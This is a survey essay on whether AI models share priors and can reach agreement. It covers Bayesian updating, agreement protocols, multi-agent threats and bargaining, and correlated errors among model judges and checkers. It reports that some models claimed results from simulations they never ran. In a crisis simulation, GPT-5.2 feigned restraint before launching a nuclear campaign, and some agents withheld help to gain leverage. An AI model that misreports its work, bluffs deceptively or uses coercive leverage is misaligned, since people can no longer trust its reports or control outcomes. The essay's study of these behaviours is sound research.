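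However, agents can make the same mistake without copying each other. Anyone who watches the sky without instruments may conclude that the sun goes around the earth. Models that reason from incomplete evidence may all get the same hard questions wrong, and similar architectures may lead to similar mistakes. Shared errors are therefore stronger evidence against the one-world explanation when they are arbitrary, such as a shared favorite word, than when the available evidence is misleading.

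The findings on representations are better evidence that models are alike because they learn about the same world. A vision model trained only on images can't have learned from captions which things belong together. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It trained models on separate sets of tasks in an artificial world and found that they developed similar representations when each learned several tasks. Most plausibly, models get many of their concepts from regularities in the world, and many of their particular mistakes and habits from a shared body of text.

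A direct test would be to train models on separate data and ask them to forecast events that happen afterward. Researchers could take a large collection of text from before AI writing became common and split it by source, so that no article or copy of an article appears in both halves. They would train two models on each half, using the same architecture and different random starts, and ask all four for forecasts. They would then compare the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. This would remove the effect of the shared outcome, which inflates Spiro's correlations.

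| Pair of models | If likeness comes from one world | If likeness comes from one internet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same half | Similar forecasts | Similar forecasts |
| Trained on different halves | About as similar | Clearly less similar |

The questions have to be about later events so that neither half can contain the answers. Using the same architecture throughout keeps design differences from affecting the comparison. A second round with a different architecture would show how much of the similarity is due to design.

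Existing studies cover only parts of this test. The artificial-world study used separate tasks but no real events, and the Polymarket study used recent events but models with overlapping data. *Displacement Geometry* notes that fully independent training data is unattainable at the scale of today's largest models, and calls separating shared data from shared world structure an open question. Smaller models would make the test possible, but the two halves would still contain the same proverbs, textbook errors and news agency reports in different words. If models from different halves were equally alike, a skeptic could still attribute this to what people everywhere repeat. Splitting the text by language would weaken that objection.

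### Where the models still differ

Models from different developers are far from completely alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from what the task required. Most of the models did badly on the same tasks, and their scores correlated at 0.90 on average. Claude and Gemini, which did best, correlated at only 0.12 with each other and at less than 0.20 with the rest. This conflicts with Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. With only 62 tasks, though, a correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.4.

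The census also found stable differences between models. Asked eight times each to name a cheese and a fruit, Claude Fable 5 always said gouda and mango, while most models said cheddar and apple. Models from the same family tended to share unusual answers. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar other model was from the same family, compared with the 43 that Parikh would expect from how conventional each model is. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, while several of Anthropic's fifth-generation models became less so.

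Two releases from one developer can differ more than models from different developers. On the 34 recent geopolitical questions in the Polymarket study, Claude Opus 4.1 had an average squared error of 0.10 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.23, while the two Qwen models and the two Claude Sonnet models all had between 0.14 and 0.15. There are too few questions to show which Opus release forecasts better. But these results, together with DeepSeek's two versions of one base model, suggest that knowing who developed a model is little help in predicting what that developer's next model will think.

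## Can AI systems settle differences by exchanging opinions?

Two AI systems that give different answers can exchange opinions much faster than two people can. The agreement theorems imply that the exchange should end in agreement if both systems have consistent probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and start from a common prior. Researchers have tested whether language models meet the first two requirements, and computer scientists have looked for ways to do without a common prior.

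### Do language models follow Bayes' rule?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compares how far a model's odds move after new evidence with how far its own likelihoods imply they should. In one example, a writer says they prefer "social observers" and is about to name a favorite author, who might be Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The model's actual update is the change in its odds between the two names when the remark is included. The likelihood ratio compares the probability it gives the remark after a text that has already named Austen with the probability it gives the remark after one that has named Shakespeare.

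Across 6,460 such cases, the models moved in the right direction 64% to 76% of the time, and larger models generally did better. But even the best model moved its log odds only about half as far as it should have, so a likelihood ratio of 100 had roughly the effect of a ratio of 9. Two models that updated this way would still come to agree, but would need about twice as much evidence. Noise in the measured likelihoods may explain part of the shortfall. The models were also small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and had no fine-tuning.

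Newer models update on evidence much more accurately when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds of fictional proteins so that no model could have read about them. Each model received a prior over eight classes of protein and the probability of each experimental result for each class. It then chose experiments and updated on the results. When five models had to answer at once, their posteriors soon became inaccurate, and by the end they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian would. When three of them could reason first, their posteriors were almost exact, and the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

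In a harder version of the task, the likelihoods have no simple formula. Models recognized this, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a real simulation and matched the ideal Bayesian.

Models from different developers can also reach the same posterior from the same evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models a prior for a yes-or-no question, six reports about it, and the exact reliability of the reports. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave almost exactly the right probability, and so agreed with each other.

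In these experiments, though, the prompt supplied the prior and the likelihoods. A model that forecasts an election has to come up with both on its own, and its opinions may contradict each other. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than at least 90%. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events and checked whether the answers followed rules like this one. When they asked about each event in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios in almost every test. When they asked about all the events in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

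A model can therefore be consistent within each conversation and still have no single prior that covers all its conversations. Two copies of one model may lack a common prior just because they are in different conversations.

### Opinions that harden and opinions that vanish

A Bayesian agent can't predict which way its own opinion will move. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to test six models as they reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model scored how confident each one sounded at every step. If high scores tend to rise further and low scores tend to fall further, the model is becoming entrenched.

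Models that reasoned alone became more entrenched in their initial opinions in 51 of 54 set-ups. On questions from Reddit, two lines of reasoning that started at 20% and 80% would drift about six points further apart with each step, without any new evidence. On forecasting questions, they would drift about two points further apart, and set-ups with more entrenchment produced less accurate forecasts. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 set-ups showed a statistically significant effect. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the test covers their own reasoning, not their response to outside evidence.

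*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes the opposite failure. A model initially gave a hypothesis a high probability, and researchers then showed it 25 facts in favor and 25 against. The probability dropped to 51%, as if the model had no prior. Formally combining its prior with the evidence gave 74%. Two models that responded this way would agree after reading the same 50 facts, however different their priors were, because both would have ignored their priors. They would also lose any real knowledge those priors contained.

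*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) adds that models responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and lost confidence when they saw irrelevant evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change their confidence. So two models that can calculate with explicit numbers should converge much as the theorems predict, but their response to a mixed set of news articles is harder to predict.

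### Do models have anything to disagree about?

Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to language models at all, for two reasons.

One objection is that language models have no beliefs. Aumann's agents assign probabilities to events in the world, whereas a language model assigns them to pieces of text. It may write that there is a 70% chance of rain because those words are a likely continuation of the prompt, not because it gives rain a probability of 70%. When another model disagrees, the first model computes a new response to a longer prompt rather than revising an opinion it already held.

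Second, models have no private information. Aumann's agents differ because they have observed different things, whereas two copies of one model with the same prompt differ only because the software picks words partly at random. Two models from different developers differ because the developers built systems that give different outputs for the same input. Konigsberg calls such differences *pseudo-disagreement* and thinks they are evidence about the models but not about the world. He grants that several answers may include a good one that a single answer would miss, and that widely varying answers suggest the question is ambiguous. But he denies that a debate or a vote among models has the value of a disagreement among experts.

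Experiments count against the first reason, at least for capable models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. The cases included patients who might have kidney disease and players in the party game Werewolf who might be the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet. The researchers used some of a model's answers to infer a single degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They remained accurate for kinds of decisions and subject areas that the researchers hadn't used to fit them. Weaker models were much less predictable.

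A capable model's stated probability is therefore connected to what the model does. Aumann's proof requires only the probabilities, whether or not we call them beliefs. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief changes as it reasons, so separate runs can end with different degrees of belief.

The second reason fails when models have different tools or documents. If one model has a patient's records and another has the latest research on the disease, each has evidence the other lacks. Training data can be private evidence too. A model trained on text that includes last year's election results has information that an older model doesn't. Konigsberg counts this as a difference in the function, but schooling also changes how a person responds to questions, and we still say the person has learned something.

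He compares a model whose internal activity tracks the truth to a thermometer, which tracks the temperature without believing that it is cold. But this comparison weakens his argument, because if two thermometers in a room read 15 and 25 degrees, anyone who trusted the first learns something about the room from the second.

Well-calibrated models can still improve their forecasts by comparing them. Suppose two such models have each forecast thousands of yes-or-no questions, and on some of these questions the first gave a probability of 70% and the second 40%. If the answer to those questions turned out to be yes 55% of the time, both models could lower their average squared error on them by 0.0225 by moving to 55%. Whatever the actual frequency was, it can't have been both 70% and 40%, so at least one model could have improved its forecasts by taking the other's into account. This holds whether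 the forecasts differed because of the models' documents, their training or chance.

Konigsberg's point holds when one model answers the same prompt twice and the answers differ only through random sampling. The difference then isn't evidence about the world, though averaging the answers removes some of the noise.

### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for reaching agreement that uses calibrated forecasts. For example, a doctor and a diagnostic model might assess a new patient every day. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can notice things that are hard to type in, such as how the patient reacts to touch. The model gives a probability that the patient has a disease, the doctor replies with another, and they take turns until their numbers are close. Then they find out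 whether the patient had the disease.

Neither the doctor nor the model needs a prior or Bayes' rule. Each only has to be *conversation-calibrated*. For example, on the days when the doctor said 40% and the model then replied 60%, the patient must have had the disease 60% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers in every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

This condition makes each new reply more accurate than the statement before it. On the days in the example, the doctor's average squared error is higher than the model's by exactly

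(0.60 − 0.40)² = 0.04.

The rest of the argument is the same as Aaronson's for perfect Bayesians with a common prior, and the limit on the number of rounds has the same form. On all but a fraction δ of days, the two agents' opinions will come within ε of each other in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

| What the parties tell each other | Limit on rounds | Limit if ε and δ are both 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, two parties | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
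| Probabilities, five parties | 2 × 5/(ε²δ) | 10,000 |
| Preferred treatments, two parties | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

In the last row, the doctor and the model each name only the treatment they rate best, and ε is the most by which either may rate the other's choice below their own. With more than two parties, it is enough for one of them to be calibrated with each of the others.

The method is practical because a standard algorithm can make any forecasting model conversation-calibrated, however the other party behaves. A Bayesian with a correct prior is automatically conversation-calibrated, but one with a wrong prior may not be. Collina and colleagues therefore require a track record that anyone can check, instead of assuming a shared, correct prior.

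Building that record takes many similar questions with known answers. If both parties give their numbers to the nearest ten percent, there are 121 possible pairs to check in every round. Such a record is feasible for diagnoses or weather forecasts, but not for a one-off question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100.

The parties may also agree without using all their evidence, as Ann and Ben did when both said 50% about a number they could have identified together. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, found a condition that rules this out: whenever the pooled evidence would allow a better forecast than always giving the average, at least one party must be able to do slightly better than the average on its own. Ann and Ben did not meet this condition because neither could beat the average without the other's evidence.

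If this condition holds and the parties meet a stricter form of calibration, their forecasts will be at least as accurate as the best forecast of a chosen type that uses all the evidence. Collina and colleagues prove that when perfect Bayesians have a common, correct prior, the forecast they agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear forecast, which adds up the pieces of evidence with fixed weights. The proof requires no further assumption about that prior.

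### Agreeing without a common prior

Calibration helps little when agents have no record of past answers. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies perfect Bayesians who may have different priors and who discuss a question only once. The agents can be people or AI systems, and the questions can be about values, such as how harmful an action would be. N agents discuss M questions, each with up to D possible states of the world. They succeed if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair agrees to within ε on every question.

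The agents first build a common prior and then use it:

1. They take turns stating their current probabilities, and each rules out the states in which the others would have said something else.
2. After each round, they check whether any single prior could have produced everybody's present opinions.
3. Once there is such a prior, they all adopt it and continue as in Aaronson's protocol.

Talking can create a common prior because agents' opinions fit more priors as they learn more. Suppose Ann and Ben want to know whether a number from 1 to 4 is 1 or 4. Ben thinks all four numbers are equally likely, but Ann gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. As before, Ann learns which half the number is in, and Ben learns whether it is odd or even. No common prior fits both their opinions. Ann then says the probability of 1 or 4 is 33%, which she would say only if the number was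 1 or 2. Ben now knows the number, so his opinion fits any prior, including Ann's.

Each surprising message lets at least one of the N agents rule something out. This can happen at most about D times per agent, and a surprise takes at most about N messages to reach one of them. A common prior should therefore appear within about N²D messages.

This argument assumes that agents who still disagree will soon surprise one another, which is true if they have a common prior but can be false if they don't. Alice and Bob, who had no private evidence about the dam, could repeat their figures forever without surprising each other, so the procedure can't settle a disagreement that comes from priors alone. It works for agents who have enough private evidence that, once they share it, their different priors have little effect on their conclusions.

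In a later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Nayebi compares what this procedure requires with the minimum any method could require. In the table, ν measures how far apart the priors are at the start, and the formulas omit constant factors.

| | Amount of communication |
|---|---|
| Least that any method needs in the hardest cases | MN² log(1/ε) bits |
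| Least for methods that first build a common prior in a particular way, from messages that each shift opinions only slightly | MN² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits |
| Enough for Nayebi's procedure | MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages |

Even at best, doubling the number of questions doubles the communication required, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The factor D is a bigger problem. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the world, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. For two agents and one question, the first term in the last row then allows for about 5 × 10³⁰ messages, which would take over 100 trillion years at a billion messages per second. The second row shows that methods of that kind can't avoid the factor D unless the priors start very close together.

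The upper limit on the number of calculations is far higher when agents can't calculate perfectly and have to estimate each other's opinions by sampling. Nayebi gives an example with two agents who already share a prior and need only come within 50 percentage points of each other half of the time. If they must also look somewhat like perfect Bayesians to an observer, the limit has about 19 trillion digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the universe. This limit applies to one procedure, so it doesn't show that agreement requires anywhere near that many calculations.

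If two agents' priors about a rare event differ by only about one in a billion, an agent that learns about the other's prior by sampling may need around a billion samples to notice. Such small differences matter most when the event is a disaster. Nayebi therefore recommends that people and AI systems try to agree on a short list of values and concentrate on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of trying to agree about everything.

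### When models try to agree

The theorems concern agents that follow a protocol exactly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested what language models do when they are simply asked to agree. Each agent in a group started with a random number from 0 to 50 and had no reason to prefer one number to another. In every round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their choices to one another and voted on whether to stop. The group succeeded if all its agents settled on one of the starting numbers within 50 rounds.

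Even without saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time, and groups of 16 only 33.3%. Most failures happened because the group ran out of time, not because it agreed on a bad number. Even when there were no saboteurs, warning that there might be some lowered the success rate of groups using the larger of the two models from 75.4% to 59.1%. When Berdoz and colleagues added saboteurs, success rates fell further, again mainly because groups ran out of time.

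The two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, are small and more than a year old. The larger one succeeded 67.4% of the time and the smaller one 15.8%, so current models may do much better. The task is also trivial for ordinary software, because if all the agents are honest, they need only adopt the lowest number anyone proposes. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) uses a classical algorithm to filter the proposals each language-model agent receives. With this filter, groups in which every agent could communicate with every other reached agreement in conditions where the models alone often failed.

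Agents that discuss real issues usually move closer in opinion. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes groups of ten agents that began with mixed views on subsidies for electric cars and talked for 20 rounds. When every agent could hear all the others, disagreement fell for every model tested, but by very different amounts. The study classed groups of Claude Sonnet 5 as polarizing in all five runs on this issue, but not on a four-day week, so a group's behavior depends on the topic as well as the model.

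### Consensus and truth

*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups of Llama and Mistral agents began sharply divided over a statement and always ended up agreeing with it. The agents were much more likely to accept opinions in favor of a statement than opinions against it, whether the statement was in its positive or negative form. The two forms can't both be true, so a group that agrees with both has reached at least one false consensus.

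*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of agents tended to move toward a particular opinion on each topic, wherever they had started, and made most of the change in the first round. For one model, DolphinMixtral, some of these end points favored agreeing with the statement however the researchers worded it. When discussions reach the same opinion from every starting point, the result reflects the model's own leanings rather than what the agents told each other. These models are old, but a useful test for newer ones is to have them discuss the negated statement as well.

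Even unbiased agents can reach a wrong or overconfident consensus if they misjudge how much their evidence overlaps. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, each report was right 65% of the time. Three matching reports from one source should change an agent's belief by very different amounts depending on how strongly the reports' errors are related.

| Correlation between reports from one source | What three matching reports should multiply the odds by |
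|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.9 |

Designers often tell models to count each source only once, which is correct only if the reports are copies. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction exactly, and it raised their typical error from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points when the reports were independent. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies. GPT-6 Luna, by contrast, did better with the instruction even when the reports were independent, although it rarely followed it exactly.

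The same problem limits what we can learn from a unanimous group of models. Shao and colleagues cite a formula for forecasters whose errors follow a bell curve and all have the same correlation ρ with one another. By this formula, k forecasters are worth only

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between the errors of models from different families. Their models judged claims true or false, so the formula fits only roughly, but at that correlation ten models are worth about three independent ones, and no number of models is worth four.

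## What differing priors mean when several developers deploy AI systems

If agreement among ten AI models provides only about as much evidence as agreement among three independent ones, then different developers' systems would give better second opinions if they became less alike. But those systems will also negotiate for their owners, compete and perhaps threaten one another, and in those situations a difference in beliefs can do great damage.

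### A threat that backfires

Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, imagines several developers who each deploy an AI agent to act for them. Each agent needs a prior over things it can't observe about the others, such as their commitments. Many such priors are reasonable, so developers who haven't coordinated can't expect their agents to share one. Clifton calls this the *prior selection problem*.

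In his example, one agent, the threatener, uses a threat to demand resources from another, the target. Some threateners have bound themselves to carry out the threat if the target refuses, while others are bluffing, and the target can't tell which kind it faces. Suppose the target loses 20 if it gives in, 100 if the threat is carried out, and nothing if it refuses a bluffer. If the target thinks the threat is real with probability p, its expected loss from refusing is 100p, so it gives in only if p is above 20%.

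Suppose the threatener thinks the target's p is 30%. It expects the target to pay 20 to avoid an expected loss of 30, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But the target's p is actually 10%, so its expected loss from refusing is only 10. The target refuses, and the threatener has to carry out a threat it didn't expect to carry out.

| Threatener's estimate of p | Target's actual p | Result |
|---|---|---|
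| 30% | 10% | The target refuses and loses 100 |
| 30% | 30% | The target pays 20 |
| 10% | 10% | No threat |
| 10% | 30% | No threat, although it would have worked |

If the agents share a prior for whether a threat is real, and both know they share it, the threatener's estimate is always correct. Then only the outcomes in the two middle rows can occur, and nobody carries out a threat.

Agents with different priors could also avoid the outcome in the first row, as long as the threatener knew the target's prior. The damage comes from a mistake about what the other agent believes, and a common prior is one way to prevent that mistake. It doesn't prevent extortion, since a target pays every time when the common prior is 30%. A developer who expects frequent threats against its agent therefore has a reason to hold out for a low common prior.

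The threatener in this example is also certain of its estimate. Suppose it gains 20 if the target pays and loses 50 if it has to carry out the threat. It should commit to the threat only if it is more than 71% confident that the target will pay. An agent that accounts for the chance that it has misread the other agent will make fewer threats.

### Why watching the other agent may not help

Two agents may interact repeatedly and still not learn each other's commitments. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) explains how this can happen, using the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a way to split some money and a responder either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing.

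Suppose a responder has always rejected offers below $20 out of $100 and accepted higher ones. It may be willing to give up $15 because it dislikes unfair offers and another $5 for a reputation for toughness, or it may give up $5 for the first reason and $15 for the second. Both explanations predict the same behavior in every game where reputation matters, so we can't tell from those games which is correct.

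Now a proposer meets this responder in a single game that nobody else will see. Reputation doesn't matter here, so the responder will accept anything above $15 if the first explanation is right, and anything above $5 if the second is. A proposer who is 90% confident of the second explanation should offer just over $5, because a 90% chance of keeping $95 is worth slightly more than a certain $85. A proposer who thinks the explanations equally likely should offer just over $15. If the first explanation is right, the responder will reject the confident proposer's offer, leaving that proposer with nothing, even after watching a million earlier games.

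Other evidence, such as earlier games played in secret, could distinguish between the explanations. But agents that bargain have a reason to prevent this, because a bluffer does best by behaving exactly like a committed agent until it would have to act. Agents also have to model one another's models of them, which increases the number of explanations that fit the same record.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival states in 21 simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In one of these games, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 then launched a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into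 all-out nuclear war. Those 18 turns were equally consistent with an opponent that is always restrained and one that is restrained until it is about to lose.

Pairing two copies of the same model didn't reliably prevent conflict. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 mostly found each other's signals credible, yet their game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns. Payne ran only one such game for each model, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but not how common they are. The models are also now several releases old.

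### Can developers agree on a prior in advance?

Clifton suggests three remedies, each requiring less cooperation than the last. The developers could build one agent together. They could build separate agents but agree on how they learn, so that the agents always draw the same conclusions from the same public evidence. Or they could agree only on a procedure for the most dangerous encounters, including a rule for setting a common probability.

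The rule could be to use the probability that best fits the data both agents have seen. Suppose both have seen 50 comparable threats, 8 of which were real. The probability with the smallest average squared error on those cases is 8/50, or 16%. Both agents then use 16%, so the threatener knows the target will refuse and makes no threat.

Averaging the agents' stated probabilities would be simpler, but Clifton points out that this would reward lying. If both think a threat is 30% likely to be real, the target can report 0%, bring the average down to 15% and refuse to pay.

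The data-fitting rule requires somebody to decide which past threats are comparable, and two developers may disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the prior. An agent may also not believe the agreed figure. A target that privately thinks the threat is 50% likely to be real would rather pay 20 than face an expected loss of 50, whatever the rule prescribes. So the developers must build agents that will act on the agreed figure, and each must be able to check that the other has done so.

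Rohin Shah, who summarized Clifton's argument in the Alignment Newsletter in 2020, agreed that the problem is hard but preferred to describe it more simply, saying that an agent's best action depends on who its partner is, which it may not know. In the online discussion, Shah added that developers who could coordinate closely enough to fix their agents' priors would just deploy one agent. Another commenter replied that people may want many agents, so that no single failure is fatal and nobody gains too much power. Developers may also be able to agree on a few rules but not on everything their agents will do.

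Shah also doubted that two agents can both have complete Bayesian beliefs about each other, since each would need beliefs about an agent that has beliefs about it. This resembles the grain of truth problem. Clifton answered that game theorists usually avoid the regress by assuming a common prior, and that somebody then has to choose that prior, which is the problem he started with. He conceded that his approach wasn't yet practical. But it shows that the danger would remain even if the agents were perfect reasoners, a question Shah's description doesn't settle.

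*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that agents able to make binding commitments can promise to cooperate, but can also make more credible threats. Some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control. Rivals might also race to commit first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists proposed safeguards, including ways for agents to disclose private information conditionally, and restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to leave any party worse off.

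### One system for owners who disagree

Suppose the developers, or two countries, build one system together but keep their different priors. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) work out what the system should do by looking for *Pareto-optimal* policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other, when each owner judges by their own beliefs and values.

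In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects

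0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Alice and Bob both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the color. But a robot that gives fixed weights to their interests can't carry it out, because the color doesn't affect how much either of them likes cake. If the weights are roughly equal, the robot will always split the cake.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal system must shift its weights as it learns:

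weight on an owner = starting weight × probability that the owner's prior gave to what the system has observed.

At each step, the system chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the owners' expected utilities, each calculated from that owner's beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so she gets it all. If they had been only 60% confident in their opposite predictions, the weights would have been 0.3 and 0.2, and the system would have split the cake.

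When the owners have the same prior, their relative weights never change. This special case is Harsanyi's theorem on combining the interests of people who share the same beliefs.

### Who pays when a prior is wrong?

If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing instead of the 20 he would have had from an even split. He agreed to this because he thought red was unlikely. An outsider with a single opinion about the color can't think that both owners gain on average from the deal, because Alice gains only if red is more than two-thirds likely, and Bob gains only if green is. So the theorem shows what deal two people with different priors would sign, but it doesn't show that the deal is good for them.

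The stakes grow when a system makes many decisions. Suppose Carol and Dan, who disagreed about whether a coin was fair, start with equal influence over an AI system that watches the tosses. The ratio of Carol's influence to Dan's is Z from the proof of the merging theorem, which goes to 4 if the coin is fair and to 0 if it is biased. If the coin is biased, Carol therefore loses her influence over everything the system does, including decisions unrelated to coins.

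Dan's influence can shrink by a factor of at most four, because he gave Carol's view a 25% chance. For an owner who gives the other's prior a weight of 1%, the limit is a factor of 100. An owner who has ruled out what the other believes has no such limit, so agreeing to such a system would be reckless for them. If the two priors merge, the weights eventually settle and both owners keep some influence.

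An owner who has lost most of their influence also has a reason to leave. Critch and Russell say these deals could make negotiations more successful if the owners are still willing to honor them after the bets are settled. They hope shared systems will become attractive enough to keep countries from racing to build their own. But a country that had lost its bets could withdraw its engineers and start such a race late. The owners could reduce this risk by capping how far the weights can move, though each would then expect a little less from the deal.

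Critch (2017) lists other gaps in a longer treatment, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. A system that serves one owner and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, so the owners still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each must expect a better result from the deal than from walking away. They may also misreport their beliefs and values to get better terms. The theorem assumes that the owners have common knowledge of each other's priors and have finished learning from them, so it doesn't cover a case where Alice knows that Bob has already seen the cake.

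### When systems agree too much

If all the developers' agents had the same prior, none would bet against it, and the threat and the cake bet would disappear. But there would also be much less reason to have one system check another, because a reviewer would approve mistakes it would make itself.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how useful a second model is. The share of the more accurate model's errors that the second one exposes by disagreeing is

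1 − (rate at which both accept a false claim ÷ the more accurate model's error rate).

For two models that each accept 25% of false claims, this share would be 75% if their errors were independent. At the measured correlations, it is about 56% for models from different families and 48% for models from the same family. In the worst reported case, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, 37% of the claims that both models accepted in writing were false.

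Larger panels don't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. People disagree about many of the questions, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten judges, whose unanimous verdict was worth about 3.5 independent verdicts.

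Other tests had more encouraging results for models from different developers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as checkers of other systems' work. Their sets of errors overlapped on average by only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding tasks. Low overlap alone doesn't prove independence, though. Two independent checkers that were each wrong 28% of the time would share about 16% of their combined errors.

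How much a different model helps also depends on the kind of mistake. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a strong reviewer from another developer found 58% of factual errors, compared with 48% for a same-model review, and 53% of inconsistencies, compared with 37%. On code, the outside reviewer raised more false alarms, and the same-model review did better overall. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a model of the same size from another family could check answers as well as a much stronger model. A stronger checker helped when models had to recall facts without answer options.

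Someone choosing a checker should first ask how accurate it is, then test how many of this particular author's mistakes it catches, because knowing who developed the checker is a poor substitute for that test.

Diversity can even help agents bargain. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) had pairs of models negotiate over shared resources. When their goals conflicted most, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together achieved 79.8% of the best possible joint result, while pairs of identical models achieved 68.2% and 63.7%. The advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible. Similarity helps more when agents must coordinate without talking. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), models from the same family did this better than mixed groups, presumably because similar models can better predict each other's choices.

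### Differences that evidence need not remove

Shared evidence can reduce a difference in beliefs, but a difference in goals may remain even when agents agree about all the facts. Once Alice and Bob see the cake, they agree about its color, but both will still want to eat it. Even a common prior may not determine what the agents should do. Clifton describes a repeated game in which taking turns gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, while a different schedule gives each about 0.9. Each arrangement is fair by some standard. If two agents insist on different arrangements, they could clash in every round even though they agree about everything either has observed.

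Recent experiments suggest that many failures between agents are of this second kind. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested leading models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as buyers and sellers in negotiations. Swapping which model was the buyer changed the buyer's share of the gains by 7 to 18 percentage points, while differences in patience changed it by about 35. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help one another at no loss to themselves, but some didn't. Their private reasoning suggested that most understood the task and withheld help to gain leverage. Such reasoning may not show what caused a choice, and at least one model did badly simply because it was less competent.

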